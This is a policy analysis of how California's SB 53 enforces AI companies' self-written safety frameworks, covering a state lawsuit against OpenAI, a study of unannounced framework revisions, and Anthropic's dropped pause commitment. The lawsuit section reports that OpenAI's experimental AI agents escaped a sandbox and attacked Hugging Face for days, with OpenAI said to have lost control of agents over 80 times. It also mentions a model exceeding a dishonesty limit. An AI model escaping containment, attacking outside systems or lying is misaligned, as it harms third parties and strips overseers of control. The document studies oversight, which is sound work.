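The Midas Project has a better case on loss of control. OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates how severe and how likely such harm is. If it made that estimate for Astra, SB 53 required it to summarize the results in the model's transparency report. If it didn't, it may have broken its framework. OpenAI did publish results under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that document contains no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI has the least room to dispute the summary requirement, because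 the legislature imposed it regardless of what the company chose to write.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July hack of Hugging Face. His office had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29. The California Department of Justice described the investigation as separate from its broader monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with state law.

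The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that hundreds of AI agents, running on experimental OpenAI models, attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face told it. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

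The older laws have advantages for the state. Bonta wants money and a court order to stop OpenAI's risky testing, while SB 53's penalty section offers only money. The older laws also let the state argue that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. A case based only on OpenAI's framework would be harder to win. The framework states that OpenAI runs models in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with limited internet access by default. The agents got out, so the state could argue that OpenAI broke this commitment. But the framework doesn't promise that the sandbox will contain them, so OpenAI could reply that it kept its commitment by using one.

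OpenAI could also argue that its framework's risk assessments didn't apply to the models that attacked Hugging Face, because those models were experimental. The assessments cover released models, but they cover models used internally only "in some cases".

A company's own policies can still matter under the older laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. If the state can prove this, the evidence could help show that OpenAI misled people, even if the company broke no clause of its published framework.

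The investigation has also been slow to produce evidence. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. This is only the state's account; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state struggles to get records about an attack that the victim itself discovered, it would probably struggle more to learn whether OpenAI's staff privately thought a particular test was warranted.

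### Whether fines reward weaker promises

One argument against enforcing self-written commitments is that it may teach companies to commit to less. It has three premises:

1. A company can break only the commitments it has made.
2. Breaking a commitment costs money.
3. Making fewer or weaker commitments costs little.

If all three are true, a company can save money by writing a weaker framework. Suppose *p* is the chance that the company will break a promise, *q* is the chance that the state will then prove it and win a penalty, and *F* is the fine. The promise adds *p × q × F* to the company's expected costs. The company can lower *p* by weakening the promise and *q* by making it vague.

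The xAI case shows that clear promises make violations much easier to catch. According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, but anyone could compare the two numbers. If xAI had promised only to keep dishonesty at "an acceptable level", there would have been almost no basis for comparison. xAI risked no fine because SB 53 was not yet in force.

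The first premise is true of SB 53's duty to follow a framework, but companies also have duties that they didn't write. They must publish transparency reports, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements, and laws on nuisance and unfair competition still apply to them. A weaker framework reduces a company's legal risk, but even a company with a very weak one could face a lawsuit like the one over Hugging Face.

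The second premise has little support so far, because no company appears to have paid anything. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a leading developer. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion in 2026. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 200 maximum fines would equal 1 percent of a year's revenue.

Suppose a developer of that size is considering a promise to have outsiders test every new model. It estimates a 5 percent chance that it will break the promise in a given year, and a 20 percent chance that the state would then win the full $1 million. The promise adds only $10,000 to the penalties it should expect that year. If the testing delayed a model by a week, and that model would have raised revenue by 1 percent, the delay would cost the developer almost $4 million. The developer would therefore have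 a much stronger commercial reason than legal reason to avoid the promise.

The small fine therefore weakens both the argument that penalties discourage companies from making promises and the argument that penalties make companies keep them. A larger fine would have more of both effects. If a promised test costs $50,000 to run, a company facing a $100 million fine will probably just run it. If the promise is to hold back a model worth billions of dollars, the company has more reason to delete the promise from its framework. Larger fines would tend to protect promises that are cheap to keep and discourage expensive ones, unless the law also limited what companies could remove.

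A company that breaks its own safety commitments risks more than a fine. A lawsuit takes up executives' time and can expose embarrassing records, and the broken promise could help victims in a later negligence case. Company lawyers may therefore prefer cautiously worded commitments even if they aren't worried about a $1 million penalty.

The third premise is mostly right, though weakening a promise can damage a company's reputation. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, the Future of Life Institute urged it to reverse the change and "restore credibility". But the institute also praised Anthropic's framework as "comparatively detailed", so its criticism was not a severe punishment. It is unclear whether Anthropic lost any customers over the change.

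A company can sensibly support a stronger law while avoiding extra promises in its own framework. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes OpenAI's call for a stronger law as a break with the usual assumption that companies prefer less regulation. But a new legal duty would also bind OpenAI's competitors, while an extra promise in its own framework would bind only OpenAI.

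Competition seems to explain Anthropic's retreat better than the risk of fines does. Anthropic had made its promise to pause in a voluntary policy, which it had already separated from its legal framework, so breaking the promise was unlikely to bring a fine under SB 53. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

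### Separate documents for the law

A company can also retain a strong promise but put it in a document that the law probably doesn't enforce. Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated the frameworks they publish to comply with the law from their older safety policies.

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

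Anthropic's legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers some risks that the thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy do not. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists those thresholds as chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in important fields such as AI development. The compliance framework also assesses cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. Only the voluntary list includes automated research, although such research could speed up the development of much more dangerous models.

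Several of Anthropic's more demanding procedures are in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has rules for regular risk reports, outside review of those reports, a public safety roadmap, and decisions that depend on competitors. Anthropic mentions none of these in its summary of the compliance framework, which describes risk tiers, an approach to safeguards, protection of model weights, and responses to incidents. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and says that it attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers. If so, the Attorney General could check whether Anthropic had assigned a tier, but would find it much harder to show that the tier required the company to do anything specific.

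OpenAI published its separate legal document on May 28, 2026, more than three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Until then, the Preparedness Framework was presumably the one SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. OpenAI had defended its conduct by interpreting that document rather than by denying that it was binding. In its May announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach.

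| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice real help, compared with tools available in 2021 | Almost the same definition, now called Tier 2 |
| Release of a dangerous model | Only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Much the same, if the risk is above "acceptable" levels |
| Safeguards against misaligned behavior | Required for some models rated High in cybersecurity | No specific safeguards |
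| Outside testing of safeguards | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it thinks the release warrants it and good testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek it |
| Relaxing safeguards because of a rival's model | Allowed, with a public acknowledgment and other conditions | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | No assessment, according to the Midas Project | Three tiers, most of them "exploratory" |

OpenAI moved its main weapons threshold and its basic promise about releases into the legal document, and added loss of control as a category. But it left out the safeguards at the center of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to different protections for each tier, but in the legal document it promises only "appropriate" ones. If OpenAI released a similar model today, the Midas Project would have no specific clause in that document to cite.

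OpenAI's legal document omits the clause on competitors' models. It therefore doesn't expressly let OpenAI relax safeguards because a rival has done so, but it also doesn't require OpenAI to announce such a decision. Since OpenAI judges what level of risk is acceptable, it could take rivals' models into account without mentioning them.

Given the dates, OpenAI might have written a looser document because of the accusation, but it might also have had other reasons. The new document also covers the EU's code of practice, and OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework defines catastrophic risk differently from the laws. Anthropic also wanted one document for several legal requirements, and it separated its documents before anyone had accused it of violating SB 53.

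Keeping voluntary policies separate from enforceable ones may preserve some ambitious commitments. If every safety policy became enforceable as soon as a company published it, lawyers might insist on removing anything experimental. With a voluntary policy, a company can try a new kind of outside review and publish what it learns. The public benefits while the company follows the policy but has less protection if it stops.

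OpenAI's legal framework also shows how closely a company's promises can track legal requirements, with stronger commitments where European rules call for them. OpenAI promises to write and carry out a plan to correct any failure to follow the framework, but only "for the EU Code of Practice", and makes no equivalent promise for California. It also commits to updating its report on a model if the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, but only for models covered by the EU's AI Act.

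The Attorney General could try to enforce the voluntary documents too. SB 53 defines a framework as written protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and both companies' older policies fit that description. OpenAI's legal framework also says that the two documents "together" describe its practices, and refers readers to the older one for more detail about decisions to release models. But California requires only one framework, and OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as that one. A court might also worry that enforcing every safety policy would discourage companies from publishing them.

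The ban on misleading statements may give the state another way to enforce these commitments. It covers statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If Anthropic claimed that an outside reviewer had examined a risk report when none had, it could break the law even though the promise of a review was voluntary. The state would have a much weaker case if Anthropic admitted that it had skipped the review.

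## Weakening a framework by revising it

Under SB 53, a developer that doesn't want to keep a commitment can rewrite it instead of breaking it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Any revision raises three separate questions: whether it weakens a commitment, whether the developer says so, and whether the change is justified.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares old and new versions of the main frameworks, including Meta's. Until April 2026, Meta's framework ruled out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. The new version allows a release if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. This weakens the commitment, but Meta announced the change in its changelog, and it is easy to defend because a dangerous model with effective safeguards may be safe to release.

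Microsoft was less open about a smaller change. In February 2026, it changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. In its changelog, Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" but did not say that the discussions would become less frequent. California and the EU both require a review about once a year, so Microsoft seems to have weakened its voluntary promise to match the legal minimum.

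### How Zhu measured the changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each developer's own account of what it had changed. These accounts were changelogs, announcements or redlines, which are copies of the document with every edit marked. The collection has 43 framework files and nine related documents. Only seven of the developers had published more than one numbered or dated version. Those seven had made 19 revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of them in full for the main results.

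For each revision, the method had four steps:

1. List every commitment in the old version, meaning any statement in which the developer takes on a practice, whether it "must", "will" or "may" do so.
2. Find the matching passage in the new version, and note any commitments that are new.
3. Decide whether each change is material. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result.
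4. Check whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

This produced 710 entries. Zhu classed a material change as *announced* if the account passed the check in step 4, as Meta's did. A change was *partly announced* if the account identified the subject but not how it had changed, as with Microsoft's "adjusting". It was *silent* if the account didn't identify the change at all.

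OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The earlier version included a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. The new version has only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not list this change among the twelve items in its changelog.

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways, because a partly announced change could count either way:

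- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 unannounced. The strict rate counts both partly announced and unannounced changes, which gives (118 + 134) ÷ 392, or 64 percent. The lenient rate counts only unannounced changes, which gives 118 ÷ 392, or 30 percent.

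| Revision | Material changes | Weaker, removed or moved elsewhere | Stronger | New | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (2025) | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
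| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 (2026) | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions (2025–2026) | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

The rates depend on how small the units being counted are. If a company writes in its changelog that it loosened its testing rules, and Zhu counts ten separate rules, that one vague sentence can leave ten changes only partly announced. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. Readers can therefore learn a fair amount from the developer's account about which parts of a framework changed,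 but they usually have to compare the two texts to find out whether a particular promise remains.

Longer accounts were not much better. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its 2026 rewrite, and the strict rate was still 67 percent. The number of separate items in an account correlated more closely with the rate, but that could be chance, since there were only eight revisions to compare.

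Redlines did better at showing what had changed. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, it materially changed five commitments, and its redline marked all five. Someone who read only the changelog and the version history would have missed one of these changes and found only a vague hint of another. But a redline marks a corrected typo the same way as a lost commitment, and it doesn't indicate whether a change strengthens or weakens the framework.

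### Most changes weakened a commitment

Across all twelve revisions, developers weakened, removed or moved 230 existing commitments and strengthened 77, so about 75 percent of these changes count as weakening. That share includes commitments that became stronger in one way and weaker in another, which Zhu counts as weaker. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70 percent.

The figure leaves out the 173 new commitments. Meta alone added 57 in 2026, so its new framework may well require more overall even though it loosened some older promises. Zhu also gives every change equal weight. A company that dropped a promise to pause and added three promises to hold meetings would have one weakening and three additions, but those counts would be weak evidence of whether its models had become safer.

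Developers were less open about changes that weakened their commitments than about changes that strengthened them. On the strict reading, 70 percent of the weakening changes were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52 percent of the strengthening changes (28 of 54). In its 2026 revision, Google DeepMind fully announced the changes to eight of the ten commitments it strengthened and to none of the six it weakened.

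An earlier Google DeepMind revision shows how a company can describe a weakening as an improvement. One threshold in its framework had covered a model that led to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September 2025 the company changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The revision removed the number and the period that outsiders could have checked against.

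The gap between weakenings and strengthenings in Zhu's data is real but less solid than it looks from the percentages. On the lenient reading it almost disappears, because 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings were silent. Developers were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change completely, but they were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions, but four of those seven had four or fewer strengthenings. In Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, the rates were 77 percent for weakenings and 75 percent for strengthenings, which was three commitments out of four.

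The gap may be unintentional. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs may be the ones who championed the new measures. A team that has spent months designing a new kind of report will naturally write about the report, and may not think to mention that a testing deadline was dropped in the process.

### Revisions with no account

xAI revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026, and Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation for any of them. The first revision changed almost nothing. The most recent, dated June 30, 2026, made 44 material changes, and 24 of them weakened or removed a commitment.

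One of the 24 was the limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, which Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded. The June version has no such number, and xAI now applies its own criteria to decide whether each risk is "acceptable".

SB 53 was in force by then. If xAI meets the law's revenue test, it had until July 30 to publish a justification. Zhu, who finalized the study's coding rules on September 3, records no explanation for the revision. xAI may have posted one that Zhu didn't find. But if it published nothing, the Attorney General would have an unusually simple case, needing only to show that the justification doesn't exist.

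Companies have also changed a framework without changing its version number. Zhu found nine files that a developer had replaced in this way, mostly to fix typos or links. Meta made a more serious change. By late March 2025, it had replaced its version 1.1 with a different text under the same number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, but the replacement left out those that would only match them.

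### How reliable the figures are

Zhu was the only person who classified the changes. A version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assisted with the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed the entries that seemed most doubtful. To check the results, Zhu had the same model repeat the work three times and gave a sample of 50 entries to two other Claude models. Using Claude is not ideal because Anthropic is one of the companies in the study, although Anthropic's results are close to the average.

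The two other models' ratings almost perfectly matched Zhu's on which changes were material and whether they made a commitment weaker or stronger. Agreement was much lower on whether a change was announced, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion is 0.667. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was fully or only partly announced.

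The lenient rate also fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that developers' accounts leave most changes unclear, but how many changes they leave out entirely is much less certain.

Many of these documents are also not the ones that SB 53 enforces. Three of the eight revisions with an account came before the law took effect, and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite was of its voluntary policy. The high rates are therefore not evidence that developers broke the law. There is also no sign yet that the law has made them more open. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three earlier revisions and 67 percent for the five later ones, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend.

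The legal documents may be harder to study. The changelog in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. When Zhu looked, the company had removed the first three from the website that hosts the document. The public could read what Anthropic said it had changed in a legally binding text but could not check whether that description was accurate.

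### Why a justification is not enough

A justification explains why a company changed its framework, but it doesn't have to list the changes. In March 2026 Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four categories of its compliance framework "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", according to its changelog. This explanation probably satisfies SB 53, which sets no standard for a justification. But a reader can't tell from it whether the tiers became easier or harder to reach, and the earlier version is no longer available for comparison. The changelog that the EU's code requires could be just as general.

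Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would satisfy this requirement. Anthropic has published redlines for five of the eight revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the practice is voluntary, and it did not publish one for the 2026 rewrite, which was by far the most important.

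The duty would take developers very little work, because they already know what they changed and any word processor can mark the edits. The list would be more valuable than the redline, which anyone with both versions can make, because it would commit the company to its own description of each change. SB 53 already bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a company that listed a weakening as a clarification might be breaking the law.

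Letting companies comply by publishing a redline, which marks every edit, would undercut a requirement to list the material changes. A redline of a complete rewrite would be almost entirely marked up, and a reader might struggle to find ten important edits among hundreds of trivial ones. Zhu acknowledges that companies might mark every edit without flagging the material ones. A better rule would require both the redline and the list, and would make companies keep old versions online.

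Developers would still decide which changes were material, a term that SB 53 doesn't define. The longer list of criteria in Zhu's study could serve as a definition. But even a perfect list would only ensure that people knew when a company weakened its framework, and wouldn't stop the company from doing it.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic announced the most prominent weakening so far. On February 24, 2026, it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause if the company couldn't make a model safe enough.

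Anthropic had already weakened that promise once, with much less publicity. In the 2023 version, it committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, if a model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" and could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. In the changelog, the company instead said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

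The same revision widened the exception that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, explains that the 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0 on, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. None of the eleven items in version 2.0's changelog mentions this change.

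Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It also included a promise to pause training if a new model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security before that security was in place. Version 3.0 removed both commitments.

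| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will pause if it can't keep risk acceptable, with an exception for less careful rivals | Anthropic will delay in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| Protecting model weights from foreign governments | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | New duties once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | New duties only at a much higher threshold |
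| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Sabotage by AI models | No separate category | A category of its own |
| Reports | Separate reports on abilities and safeguards | A regular report on overall risk, including some models used only inside the company |
| Plans | Later safety levels mostly undefined | A public list of dated but non-binding goals |

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic gave up promises about future models but did not lower any safeguard it was already using. In most cases, the old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if its rivals were less careful, while the new one sets a lower standard that Anthropic will raise if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead.

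Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research at a convenient time. Under version 2.2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a detailed argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

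Critics of self-written rules fear that a company will drop a commitment shortly before it would apply, as happened here. Anthropic gave up the obligation but still did the work. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for each clearly more capable model, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement.

Anthropic was open about the pause but not about all the other changes. Zhu classes 28 of the rewrite's 86 material changes as announced, 31 as partly announced and 27 as silent. One silent change removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another removed plans for security audits, including regular tests by leading outside experts. The nearest equivalent is now a vaguer passage in the compliance framework, where the state can enforce it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version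 3.0* (2026) calls the new version a comprehensive rewrite and links to a blog post for the details.

### Whether Anthropic's reasons justify the change

Anthropic's main reason was that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone if less careful ones carry on. Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement.

One reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and better models are available by the time such trials finish. This is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a weaker reason to drop the pause, because Anthropic had handled the same uncertainty by applying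 the stricter safeguards anyway.

Anthropic also found that no single company could provide some of the safeguards it might need. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, judged it "currently not possible" to secure a model against the most capable state hackers without help from the national security community. Under the old policy, a model that needed such protection could have meant an indefinite pause. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought that would go against the policy's purpose. The company deserves some credit for not doing so, since a quiet redefinition would have attracted much less criticism.

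The remaining reason was political. Anthropic had hoped governments would be ready to act by the time its models became this capable, but found they had moved slowly and become more interested in economic growth and competitiveness. This makes acting alone harder to justify, but it also makes a company's own promises more important, because there are fewer other safeguards to rely on.

The argument about competitors is the strongest of the four, but it rests on a prediction. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared, having to stop while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". The old policy also had an exception for that situation. Williams and Freund reply that using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Anthropic faces much the same temptation under the new policy, because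 it can still cite its rivals to justify going ahead, though it now has to explain the comparison publicly.

### Reactions to the rewrite

Williams and Freund, who were writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, began with a negative view of the policy and became more positive as they studied it. They think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the danger was serious, and they doubt that publishing a report of high risk would have the same effect. But they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they would rather the company be honest about this than leave in place a promise it won't keep.

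They also valued the new reports, because no other developer explained in a structured way why it decided to go ahead with a model. They mainly complained that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They thought it could have made more firm promises with little downside, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

Their preference for honesty is a persuasive reason to choose an honest policy over a false one, but a less persuasive defense of the particular policy Anthropic chose, because the company could have been equally honest about a narrower retreat. For example, it could have promised to pause for up to three months while it tried to fix a problem, and admitted that it would not wait longer.

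Other critics objected that Anthropic had let people think its promise was firmer than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded part of this in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". A reader commenting on the essay on the forum LessWrong quoted an earlier description of such policies, which said a company would delay a model "if needed". The reader thought it would be strange if this had secretly meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

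*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an essay from before the rewrite, had already pointed out this ambiguity. It called Anthropic's presentation misleading because the policy didn't strictly require a pause and the author didn't expect one. But few people outside the field would have read the exceptions so closely. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* treated the pause as the policy's central promise, as Anthropic's own opening sentence had.

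Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would follow Anthropic in weakening their promises but not in publishing more about their risks. Meta gave up its flat ban on releasing high-risk models six weeks later, but that is weak evidence of imitation. OpenAI had allowed such releases with safeguards for years, and Meta's framework added far more commitments than it loosened.

### Later versions

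Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened it. Version 3.2 let the company's oversight trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted part of a public report. But version 3.4 also narrowed access inside the company. Anthropic had promised to share full reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and it now promised to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic stated this change clearly in the changelog and explained that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

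The threshold for automated AI research is a better test of how much a revision can change, because Anthropic rewrote it twice in four months. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 set it at the point where either models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or AI had doubled the rate of progress that people would have achieved without it. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI systems by 9, for example, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

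Anthropic called the changes in version 3.1 of its safety framework "mostly clarificatory". Zhu found that the revision weakened four commitments, added one and strengthened none.

Version 3.4 narrowed the second test. Anthropic explained that steady or slowing AI progress overall would not cross the threshold, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Suppose that human researchers alone would have slowed to a 3-fold gain per year, but AI tools keep the gain at 9-fold, the same as the year before. A 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains, so AI has doubled the rate of progress. Version 3.1 might have counted that as crossing the threshold, but version 3.4 doesn't, because progress is no faster than the year before.

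Anthropic narrowed the threshold because it wants it to mark the point at which AI systems begin to improve themselves faster and faster, and steady progress may not accelerate. But several other duties depend on the same threshold, including the promises to delay a model in certain competitive situations, so narrowing it makes those duties less likely to apply.

On July 24, 16 days after version 3.4 took effect, Anthropic also revised the matching threshold in its compliance framework. It said it did this to align the framework with the updated Responsible Scaling Policy. In effect, Anthropic justified changing a binding document by citing its own change to a voluntary one. SB 53 doesn't appear to forbid this.

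Anthropic keeps a better public record of its non-binding goals than of its compliance framework. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of each goal that the company has completed or significantly changed. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty program. Anthropic reported that it finished in October, almost three months early. Readers can compare that result with the original goal, but nobody can make a similar comparison with the first three versions of the compliance framework.

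In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a model anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a delay to the release. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

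The delay is evidence that a company can slow down without having promised to, and perhaps at little financial cost, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning. But six weeks is short, and a longer pause might worry investors more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still called pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable", though he added that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

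Anthropic alone decided that this delay was necessary and will decide when to end it. By version 3.4, its policy stated that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even where no specific commitment applied. Anthropic would still have kept that promise if it had considered a pause in November and decided against one.

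## Whether regulators can judge if a framework is adequate

An official can check whether a company has followed its framework by comparing what the company did with what it wrote. To judge whether the framework is adequate, the official also needs a standard, such as the highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe, evidence about the company's models and safeguards, including evidence the company hasn't published, and staff who can understand that evidence. If the framework is too weak, the official needs the power to order a change.

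The hypothetical company described earlier set its threshold for biological weapons so high that its safeguards might never apply. A fully equipped regulator could compare that threshold with a legal limit, have a virologist read the complete test results, and order the company to lower the threshold. If there were no legal limit, the regulator would have only its own opinion to set against the company's. It could do little more than publish a critical letter if it lacked the power to order a change.

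| What a regulator needs | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act | A duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, with no numerical limit |
| Evidence | Public documents, confidential summaries and subpoenas | Much the same, plus any further reports a new office requires | Unredacted frameworks, a report on each model, documents on request and the regulator's own tests |
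| Technical staff | No dedicated office | A new office that developers pay for | The AI Office and a panel of outside experts |
| Power to order a change | None under SB 53 | Apparently none over what a framework contains | Can require safeguards or withdraw a model |

### California's two agencies

California divides oversight between two bodies, neither of which specializes in AI. The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The companies write those summaries, and SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the test results behind them. If a company wrote that its strongest internal model posed little risk, the office would have almost nothing to check the claim against.

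From 2027 the office must also publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, without identifying the companies. The report could help legislators see what is going wrong, but it won't cover the quality of the frameworks.

The Attorney General can subpoena more evidence, though the OpenAI investigation suggests this can be slow. The office can also hire experts for a particular case, but SB 53 contains no standard of adequacy for them to apply.

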